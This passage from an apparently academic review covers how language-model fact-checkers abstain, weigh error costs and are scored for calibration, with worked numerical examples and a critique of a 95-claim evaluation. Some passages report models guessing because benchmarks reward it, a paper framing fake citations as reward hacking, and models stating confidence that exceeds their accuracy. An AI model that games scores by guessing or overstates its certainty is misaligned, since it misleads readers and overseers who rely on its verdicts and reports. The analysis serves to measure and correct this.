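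In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat relying on stored knowledge instead of the evidence as a failure. They argue that stored knowledge may be out of date or wrong, and that accuracy alone cannot show whether a verdict depended on the evidence. Their test updates the one from 2022 by removing the sentences the model itself cited. The model judges a claim and cites its evidence, the program deletes those sentences, and the model judges the claim again from what is left. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

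If *a₀* is the accuracy before any removal and *a₁* the accuracy after the first, the immediate sensitivity is 1 − *a₁*/*a₀*. A model that relied entirely on the deleted sentences would switch to "not enough information" and score 1. A model whose accuracy fell from 80 to 60 per cent would score 0.25. Deng and colleagues found that current models often kept their verdicts after repeated removals, sometimes citing an unrelated sentence in place of the deleted one.

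If a verdict stays the same after the first deletion, that doesn't prove the model used its memory. The remaining text may contain another sentence that supports the verdict, or the model may have cited the wrong sentence and left the right one in place. Deng and colleagues note that FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence for each claim, not all of it. Later rounds remove more of the remaining evidence, so a verdict that persists to the end is harder to explain without memory.

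Other papers take positions in between. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) does not count a decisive verdict as a clear error when the evidence was withheld, because the model may have answered from memory. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) labels each verdict with one of five source levels, ranging from direct checks, such as running code, to the model's own knowledge without external evidence. Readers can then see when a verdict has no external source, but the system assigns the label itself, so the label may be inaccurate.

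The stricter view is right for a system that promises references. A reader who follows a citation and finds that it does not support the verdict cannot tell whether the verdict came from a fact the model had learnt or from a lucky guess. Guesses succeed more often here than on open questions, because there are only two decisive verdicts and some datasets lean heavily towards one of them. In the full-collection test by Pavlíček and colleagues, 60 AVeriTeC claims had at least one cited page missing from the collection, and the system still gave the right label on 23. The result does not show how many of those 23 labels came from facts the model had learnt, from guesses, or from other pages that happened to contain the answer.

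A model's memory is also least useful for claims about events too recent for its training data, which are the claims fact-checkers most need help with. A developer who wants to keep the correct answers from memory can show them separately, marked as unsourced, and reserve "supported" and "refuted" for verdicts that the packet establishes.

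## Weighing a wrong verdict against no verdict

The definition of sufficient evidence does not specify how strongly a packet must favour a verdict before a reader is justified in accepting it. That depends on how harmful a wrong verdict would be compared with no verdict. More errors are acceptable in a tool that helps an editor choose which claims to investigate than in one that labels posts in public, even if both use the same evidence.

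### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow published the standard rule for this choice in 1970, for pattern-recognition systems. Suppose a correct verdict carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of *c*. If the most probable verdict has probability *p* of being correct, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, and any less probable verdict has a higher expected penalty. The system should therefore give its most probable verdict when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, which means when *p* is above 1 − *c*, and abstain when *p* is below 1 − *c*.

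With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system then only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 0.8, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 doesn't matter. If *c* is 0.5 or more, a system choosing between "supported" and "refuted" has no reason to abstain, because the more likely of two verdicts always has a probability of at least 0.5. *c* can also vary from claim to claim, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). An unresolved claim about a medicine, for example, may do more harm than one about buses.

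Chow's rule relies on probabilities that have to be estimated separately. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when those estimates contain large errors. To address this, they proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

### When one error is worse than the other

Wrongly calling a claim "supported" and wrongly calling it "refuted" rarely do equal harm. Suppose the first error does 10 units of harm, the second does 4 and abstaining does 1, and let *q* be the probability that the claim is true. "Supported" is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected harm is 10(1 − *q*), which is less than 1 when *q* is above 0.9. "Refuted" has an expected harm of 4*q*, which is less than 1 when *q* is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.9, abstaining has the least expected harm.

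The range of probabilities in which the system should abstain shrinks as the penalty for abstaining rises. With these error penalties, the range disappears once the penalty for abstaining reaches about 2.86. The system should then answer "supported" if the probability that the claim is true is above 0.71 and "refuted" if it is below.

Suppose the bus-lane claim is read as a claim about all routes, and the system has only the operator's press release. It puts *q*, the probability that the claim is true, at 0.8 (an invented figure). "Supported" then has an expected loss of 2 and "refuted" one of 3.2. Both are higher than the loss of 1 from abstaining, so the system should abstain. If each error had a loss of 4, the threshold for "supported" would be 0.75, and the same evidence would produce that verdict.

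The search then finds the council's count of 8 per cent. Suppose such a count is 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds fall from 4 to 1 in favour of the claim to 5 to 1 against it. This puts *q* at about 0.17, so the system should answer "refuted".

Ambiguity can make the system abstain again. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the speaker meant only the operator's one route, and that the claim is 95 per cent likely to be true on that reading. Averaged over the two readings, *q* is about 0.40, so the system should abstain. More evidence about journey times would hardly help, but separate verdicts on the two readings would, because the probability that the claim is true is above 0.9 on one reading and below 0.25 on the other.

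### What happens to the claim next

A fixed penalty of 1 for abstaining stands in for whatever happens to the claim afterwards. A human may check it, the system may search again, or nobody may look at it. Researchers study the first case as "learning to defer", in which a system either uses its own prediction or passes the decision to an expert, who may be a person or another model. According to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking the expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. The expert's mistakes count too. In one experiment, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) assigns an expert a loss of 1 for a wrong answer plus a fixed 0.05 for being asked, then rescales the total.

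The table applies this reasoning to the costs of 10 and 4. The human checker costs 0.5 per claim, always reaches a decisive verdict, and is wrong equally often on true and false claims.

| What follows an abstention | Say "refuted" below | Say "supported" above |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed cost of 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| A checker who is wrong 5 per cent of the time | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| A checker who is wrong 20 per cent of the time | 0.48 | 0.85 |
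| Nobody looks; an unjudged false claim costs 3 and a true one 1 | 0.50 | 0.875 |

It is worth passing slightly more claims to a reliable human checker and far fewer to an unreliable one. An error rate of 5 per cent may be optimistic, given that AVeriTeC's first two annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the claims. When two people give different verdicts, at least one verdict does not match the reference label, although disagreement is not the same as error. The claims a system passes on are also likely to be harder than average for people to check.

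Checkers have limited time, so the burden of sending them another case depends on the length of their queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models this with a deferral penalty that depends on the current state of the system. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes another approach, which caps the share of cases on which the system may abstain and minimises the penalty for errors within that cap.

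When time is short, the system should sometimes send a checker a claim other than the one it is least certain about. Suppose the more reliable checker in the table can take only one of two claims, and the system must give an automatic verdict on the other. For a claim at *q* = 0.5, the best automatic verdict is "refuted", with an expected loss of 2, which the checker would reduce to 0.85. For a claim at *q* = 0.7, the best automatic verdict has an expected loss of 2.8, which the checker would reduce to 0.79. The system should send the second claim, because the checker would reduce its expected loss by 2.01, compared with 1.15 for the first.

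Handing the whole decision to an expert can also waste the system's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads vital signs and a doctor who takes the patient's history. If the doctor decides from the history alone, the vital signs go unused. The paper instead proposes feeding the expert's information back into the model. For the bus claim, a checker could ask the council how it timed the buses and add the answer to the evidence packet.

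Another search is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to change the decision. Suppose the bus claim is at *q* = 0.8, before the council's count turns up, and abstaining again carries a fixed loss of 1. Another search adds a loss of 0.1. If the claim is false, the search has a 60 per cent chance of finding proof, and if the claim is true, the search finds nothing against it. An empty search would raise *q* to about 0.91, just enough for "supported". The expected loss from searching and then choosing the best option is 0.9, slightly less than from abstaining at once. If the search succeeds only 45 per cent of the time, as AVeriTeC's automatic search did on 20 hand-checked claims, an empty result leaves *q* at 0.88 and the system still abstains. The expected loss is then 1.01, so the search is not quite worth making.

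An abstention may let a false claim spread if nobody follows up, which is a serious objection to treating abstention as the safe choice. In the last row of the table, where leaving a false claim unjudged has a penalty of 3, the system should answer "refuted" whenever it rates the claim as more likely false than true. It would then publish "refuted" even on a claim with an estimated 45 per cent chance of being true.

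Few fact-checkers would accept that, because readers take "refuted" to mean that the evidence goes against the claim. The result suggests that 4 was too low a penalty for a wrong "refuted", which can harm an honest speaker and make readers distrust later verdicts. If that error also has a penalty of 10, the threshold falls back to 0.25. A platform can also slow a doubtful claim by pausing recommendations of the post while a person checks it, or by showing readers the council's 8 per cent alongside an insufficient-information verdict.

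### How grading rewards guessing

Developers who sensibly weigh wrong verdicts against missing ones may still start from a model that guesses too readily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading language models encourages guessing. A correct answer normally earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it a lower mark than an answer rated fair despite factual errors.

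When a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, an answer's expected score equals its probability of being correct. Some possible answer always has a probability above zero, so to maximize its expected score, a model should never abstain. Searching for evidence does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails.

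The last premise is that developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. If they do, they will tend to favour models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
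|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. If scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would lose about 5 points per 100 questions and o4-mini about 56.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues also trace false answers to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text but cannot learn facts that appear too rarely. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis names both inability and incentive as causes but doesn't separate the two empirically. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says only that hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluation.

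The argument needs modifying for fact-checking benchmarks, because they give credit for "not enough evidence" when that is the reference label. How much guessing raises a score therefore depends on the mix of labels. On AVeriTeC, "refuted" is ten times as common as "not enough evidence", so an unsure system will tend to score higher if it leans towards "refuted". Leaning that way has no such advantage on FEVER, where the labels have equal shares.

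Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors, so that a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) therefore makes the expected score positive only when *p* is above a chosen threshold *t*. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) At a threshold of 0.75, an answer that is 80 per cent likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.2, and one that is 70 per cent likely has −0.2.

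This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *L*. Dividing both by 1 + *L* gives an error a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 1/(1 + *L*), which equals 1 − *t*. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can limit its guessing to questions with no penalty for errors.

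### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In a 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues asked four frontier models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a check in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. When the question did not mention the scoring, the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, however, a different prompt had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the improvement there is not evidence for abstention.

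The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to the stated penalty for a wrong answer. They varied it from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered almost everything. Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to answer, by applying the correct threshold for each penalty to the confidence each model had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Yet all ten averages stayed below zero, the score for always abstaining,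 because the models' stated confidence was too high.

More abstentions do not prove that a model is applying the threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Offering the option to abstain therefore had a large effect, while the threshold had almost none. The models still barely responded to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

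Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which they abstained more as the threshold rose, although GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of only 10 per cent. Moon also reports that *I-CALM* (2026), which states payoffs in the prompt without changing the model, found that rewards for abstaining had a much stronger effect than penalties for errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead builds the user's tolerance for risk into training.

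Most of these tests use questions without an evidence packet, so the rates may differ for verdict systems. They are still a good reason to have the program apply the threshold, not just mention it in the judge's instructions. A higher threshold then never produces more verdicts, though this doesn't make the verdicts accurate. Moon adjusted confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another. At a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than offering the models the option "I abstain".

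### Who sets the costs

This assumes that somebody knows how much harm a wrong verdict or a missing one would do, and usually nobody does. The harm also differs between readers. A newspaper about to print the bus claim risks more from a wrong "supported" than a curious resident does. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties based on real harm would be impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue that a benchmark can still use arbitrary thresholds as long as it states them, because it tests whether the model adapts to them.

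That reply is adequate for a benchmark, but the developer of a public service still has to choose. A rough estimate is often enough, because many verdicts do not depend on the exact figures. For a claim with *q* = 0.97, "supported" is a better answer than abstaining unless an error is more than 33 times as bad as an abstention. A developer who can say only that a wrong "supported" is between 5 and 20 times as bad as an abstention has a threshold somewhere between 0.8 and 0.95. The right choice is unclear only for claims with *q* in that range, and a person can review those first.

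A published threshold reflects a judgement about whose losses matter, though it can look like a technical setting. The cut-off of 0.8 that Chen and colleagues applied in one of their comparisons treats a wrong verdict as five times as bad as an abstention. It also treats a wrong "supported" and a wrong "refuted" as equally bad, which the bus operator and its passengers might dispute. A system with no threshold that always prints its likelier verdict still relies on a judgement, because it treats the two errors as equally bad and gives no value to abstaining. Capping the abstention rate hides the judgement further, since the cap implies how bad an abstention is without stating it. A developer can instead publish the weights it assigns to the two errors and to abstaining, so that other people can dispute them.

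### Giving readers a probability

The developer could publish the probability instead of choosing a threshold. If the system reports that the bus claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, the resident can accept it and the newspaper can keep checking. The label "insufficient information" would hide a figure that is useful to both.

A mathematical argument also supports this. Suppose a reader accepts a claim when its stated probability *q* is above the reader's own threshold *t*, and let the loss be *t* for accepting a false claim and 1 − *t* for rejecting a true one. If the probability is accurate, this policy minimizes the reader's expected loss. Then average the losses over readers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the claim is false, everyone with a threshold below *q* accepts it, and the average loss is *q*²/2. If it is true, everyone with a threshold above *q* rejects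 it, and the average loss is (1 − *q*)²/2. In both cases, the average loss is half the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth (0 or 1). Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability. As Moon notes, proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, so a system that does well on one serves a range of readers who weigh the two errors differently.

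The argument assumes that readers act on the stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users disregard low-confidence warnings, and that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from them. In their extreme case, a model gets every answer wrong and gives each one a confidence of 0 per cent. Its confidence is perfectly accurate, but a reader who looks only at the answers will be misled every time.

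A probability also doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty. The system may put the bus claim at 50 per cent because it found no evidence or because good measurements conflict, and the reader needs to know which. If users are told that the system's sources establish its verdicts, it should not label a claim "refuted" based only on how often similar claims turn out to be false, however low the probability.

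## Measuring calibration and abstention

Developers test a system on claims with known answers to check whether its published probabilities match its record and whether the claims that fall below its threshold are the ones it would get wrong. The probabilities and the threshold are useful only if they pass these checks. The scores that summarise the results measure different things, and two of them can rank the same systems in opposite orders.

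### Coverage and risk

If a system gives decisive verdicts on *A* of *N* claims and *R* of those verdicts are right, its coverage is *A*/*N*, its selective accuracy is *R*/*A*, and its selective risk, the share of decisive verdicts that are wrong, is 1 − *R*/*A*. (In conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers, "coverage" instead means how often the set contains the true answer.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that selective risk is undefined for a system that always abstains.

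The table lists five invented verdicts in order of confidence. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the system publishes that verdict and those above it and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) summarises the curve in one number, and lower is better. If *r*ₖ is the risk among the *k* most confident verdicts, the area is (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*, where *n* is the total number of verdicts. For these five verdicts it is about 0.197.

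No ordering could bring the area to zero, because two of the five verdicts are wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares each system with a perfect ordering, in which every right verdict comes before every wrong one. If a system is right on a share *a* of all claims, its selective accuracy under a perfect ordering is 100 per cent until coverage reaches *a*, and *a* divided by coverage after that. Here the perfect ordering has an area of 0.13. The system's area is larger because the wrong verdict at 0.80 comes before the right one at 0.70.

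A single point on the curve can't show how well a system chooses when to abstain. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right with one that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. As a share of all questions, the first model gives 4.95 per cent right answers and 0.05 per cent wrong ones, while the second gives 72 per cent right and 8 per cent wrong. But the second might reach 99 per cent accuracy too if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at matched coverage, adjusting one system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions.

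### Confidence and accuracy

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of verdicts in bin *k*. Suppose the evaluator splits the five verdicts at 0.75. The upper bin has an average confidence of 0.883 and an accuracy of 0.667, and the lower bin has 0.65 and 0.5. The expected calibration error is 3/5 × 0.217 + 2/5 × 0.15, or 0.19.

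The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)², where *pᵢ* is the confidence in a verdict and *yᵢ* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. It is the squared-error rule that rewards a forecaster for reporting its actual probability. The five verdicts score 0.22, mostly because of the wrong verdict at 0.80 confidence, which adds 0.64 to the sum before averaging.

### Calibration without selection, and selection without calibration

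Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 per cent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. The table compares this model with an invented system that is also right on 70 of 100 claims but is far too confident.

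| | Constant confidence | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its right verdicts | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in its wrong verdicts | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Expected calibration error (one bin) | 0 | 0.287 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.288 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selective accuracy at 70% coverage | 70% on average | 100% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong prediction drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet is won, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

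The useless system gets the better result on both calibration scores. This is less obvious for the Brier score, which gives credit for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score divides into calibration, resolution and uncertainty terms. Poor calibration raises the score, separating right verdicts from wrong ones (resolution) lowers it, and the uncertainty term depends only on overall accuracy. The constant system scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The overconfident one scores 0.288 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.288, which is worse because its calibration penalty outweighs its credit for a perfect ranking.

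A developer could fix the overconfident system by replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.98 with 0, but no such correction would help the constant one. This is because, as Rabanser and Papernot show, a correction that keeps verdicts in the same order also keeps the same verdicts above the cut-off at any given coverage, so selective accuracy at that coverage cannot change. They tested this mainly on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, clearly lowered expected calibration error but left the distance from a perfect ordering almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance most.

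Language models show the same pattern. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), temperature scaling behaved almost like the constant system. It achieved a competitive calibration error by lowering all confidences towards the model's average accuracy, but its AUROC remained poor.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found a milder version of the opposite case. On three sets of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68.4 per cent of its answers, and only 79 per cent of those were right. Its AUROC was still 0.79, so answers with lower stated confidence tended to be wrong more often. But because more than half of the answers were tied at 100, no confidence threshold can pick out the safest half.

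Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. They are right about readers who see the confidence score, but ranking matters more to a developer who can set the threshold on labelled claims, because it determines the best accuracy available at each level of coverage. A threshold taken from Chow's rule needs both good calibration and good ranking. With a threshold of 0.8, the overconfident system would publish all 100 verdicts, including the 30 wrong ones, even though a threshold of 0.985 would remove every error.

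### Two meanings of "calibrated abstention"

The phrase "calibrated abstention" covers two properties. The first is that confidence matches accuracy on decisive verdicts, so that about 80 per cent of verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The second is that the system abstains on claims that the evidence cannot settle. A system can have either property without the other. If a calibrated system withheld a fifth of its verdicts at random, the rest would stay calibrated, but its abstentions would not indicate which claims were unsettled. Another system could abstain on exactly the unsettled claims and still state 0.99 confidence for verdicts that are right 80 per cent of the time.

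The second question needs a test set that includes unsettled claims. In this invented example, the evidence settles 70 claims out of 100:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence settles the claim (70) | 50 | 6 | 14 |
| Evidence does not settle it (30) | none possible | 6 | 24 |

Abstention recall is the share of unsettled claims on which the system abstains, here 24/30, or 80 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent is the under-abstention rate. Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unsettled claims, 24/38, or 63 per cent. The over-abstention rate is the share of settled claims on which the system abstains, 14/70, or 20 per cent. Many papers combine precision *P* and recall *R* into an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 0.71 here. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) report recall and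 over-abstention, and point out that AbstentionBench, a widely used collection of tests, measures over-abstention only through precision and F1.

Recall minus the over-abstention rate measures how much better a system's abstentions are than random ones, which would make the two rates equal on average. In this example, the difference is 60 points. It would be only 10 points for a system that abstained on 40 per cent of unsettled claims and 30 per cent of settled ones, and that system's overall accuracy would not show how little its abstentions depended on the evidence.

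*I-CALM* tests whether abstentions prevent errors. Whenever the model abstains, the researchers make it give its best guess anyway. They then take the abstention rate on the claims it got wrong and subtract the rate on the claims it got right. A model that abstained on 20 of the 40 claims it got wrong and 6 of the 60 it got right would score 50 − 10, or 40 percentage points. This is slightly different from testing whether the evidence is insufficient. When a model remembers the right answer but its packet lacks it, *I-CALM* counts an abstention as a mistake, while a test based on sufficiency counts it as correct.

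Calibration scores are not enough either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that these scores do not distinguish between uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question and uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. A confidence of 0.5 may be perfectly calibrated in both cases.

### Yang's 95 claims

In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Dekun Yang tests a system that gathers evidence with web searches, academic searches and code, then answers "confirmed", "refuted" or, when it abstains, "uncertain". The paper uses "ECE" for both this system and expected calibration error, so its tables are easy to misread.

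The test has 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false. Yang compares the system with three others that use the same model, GPT-5.4, and always answer. The paper gives percentages, from which these counts follow:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Chain Evaluation | 87 | 2 | 6 | 91.6% | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 100% |
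| Step-by-step reasoning, no search | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Direct answer, no search | 92 | 3 | 0 | 96.8% | 96.8% | 100% |

Yang presents the result as a trade-off in which the system answers fewer claims to keep its accuracy high on those it answers. Compared with web search, though, the system gained no accuracy by answering fewer claims. Both made two errors, and web search gave six more correct verdicts. Since web search was wrong only twice, it must have been right on at least four of the six claims that Yang's system did not answer.

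Comparing the two systems at equal coverage doesn't put Yang's ahead. If web search also withheld its six least confident verdicts, it would have 89 left, with at most two errors. Its selective accuracy would then be at least 97.8 per cent, the figure for Yang's system, and 100 per cent if both errors were among the six withheld.

The abstentions may still have helped Yang's own system, which might have got all six claims wrong if forced to answer. Yang did not collect forced guesses, so the system's accuracy without abstaining could be anywhere from 91.6 to 97.9 per cent. Even the upper figure would only equal that of web search. Compared with the two systems without search, Yang's system made one fewer error but gave five fewer right verdicts. If abstentions score zero, that is a better result only when the penalty for an error is more than five times the credit for a right verdict.

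Every claim in the test has a true or false label, so no abstention could count as correct. Abstention precision is therefore zero, recall is undefined, and all six abstentions count as over-abstentions, a rate of 6.3 per cent. The evidence the system found for those six claims may have been too thin, but nobody checked it. The system gave five of the six its label for web pages, news and forums, but it gave most of the 95 claims the same label. Yang takes the five as a sign of sensible caution with weak sources, but they show very little unless the label is clearly less common among the answered claims.

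On the three remaining measures Yang's system does worse than web search: 0.0508 against 0.0096 for expected calibration error, 0.0385 against 0.0213 for the Brier score, and 0.0182 against 0.0082 for the area under the risk–coverage curve. Lower is better on all three. Some of the difference comes from the way the paper scores abstentions:

| Measure | Treatment of an "uncertain" verdict |
|---|---|
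| Accuracy | Wrong |
| Selective accuracy | Left out |
| Expected calibration error | Wrong, with its stated confidence |
| Brier score | A probability of 0.5 that the claim is true |
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | Wrong, ranked by its stated confidence |

Each abstention adds 0.25 to the Brier sum, whatever the claim. The six abstentions together contribute 0.016 of the system's Brier score of 0.0385. On the 89 decisive verdicts alone, the system scores about 0.024, much closer to web search's 0.0213 on all 95 claims.

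Expected calibration error treats abstentions more strangely. A confidence of 0.9 beside "uncertain" could well mean that the system is 90 per cent sure the evidence is inadequate. The formula treats it as 90 per cent confidence in a verdict that is certain to be marked wrong, so the penalty is largest when the system is most confident that it should abstain. Assigning zero confidence to every abstention would remove this penalty without changing any decisions. The risk–coverage curve reaches full coverage by including the six abstentions as errors, which contradicts the reported coverage of 93.7 per cent.

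These choices make it hard to say whether the system's confidence is worse calibrated than that of web search. Yang acknowledges that the test set is small and that web search is stronger overall. The evaluation shows that the system is accurate when it answers these 95 claims, but it can't show that the system abstains on the right ones.

### How scoring changes the ranking

Any single score over all claims has to give abstentions some value. Zhang and colleagues point out that an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer in ordinary accuracy, and the same as a right answer in the hallucination rate, which is the share of all questions answered wrongly. In accuracy minus the hallucination rate, an abstention falls halfway between the two. With identical behaviour in each ranking, Yang's system comes last of the four on accuracy, second on selective accuracy and joint first on the share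 of claims with a wrong verdict.

A low share of wrong verdicts is also easy to achieve. A system that withheld half of its verdicts at random would halve its wrong ones on average without making any better decisions. Random withholding would not raise selective accuracy on average, but that measure does not account for the downside of withholding verdicts.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* scores every abstention as a "not enough information" verdict, so some abstentions count as right. Given identical evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, a 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 and a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on 156. The larger judge abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it gave a decisive verdict. A score that penalises errors heavily could still favour the larger judge, because it gave fewer decisive verdicts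 that could be wrong.

**Class balance** changes precision and F1 even when a system's behaviour stays the same. A system with a recall of 80 per cent and an over-abstention rate of 20 per cent would have an abstention precision of 67 per cent on FEVER, where a third of claims lack sufficient evidence, but 21 per cent on AVeriTeC, where 6.2 per cent do. Its F1 score would fall from 0.73 to 0.33. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by reporting accuracy on answerable questions and the abstention rate on unanswerable ones, neither of which depends on the proportion of unanswerable questions.

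Papers also use the same word for different ratios. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a version of abstention recall that also falls when a model answers an answerable question wrongly. In the invented example, adding the six wrong verdicts on settled claims to the denominator would lower recall from 80 to 67 per cent. When a model replies in free text instead of choosing from a verdict system's fixed labels, evaluators also need a way to identify abstentions. *TIAR* (2026) uses a small language model for this, with 82.3 per cent accuracy against human annotation.

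Expected calibration error depends on the bins. The five verdicts at the start score 0.19 with two bins and 0.37 with ten bins of equal width. Overconfidence on some verdicts can cancel underconfidence on others in wide bins, while chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy in narrow ones. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system states a confidence of about 0.9 for each of 100 claims, and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins of ten. A bin will contain exactly nine right verdicts only about 39 per cent of the time. Most bins therefore show a gap, and the expected calibration error averages about 0.07, which is higher than the 0.0508 of Yang's system.

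*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves for a squared version of the measure that this bias disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of samples. Equal-width bins also cause a problem when most confidences are high, because the lower bins are nearly empty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore puts the same number of predictions in each bin. This helps, but models that repeat a few round numbers still produce large ties, which the evaluator has to divide among bins somehow.

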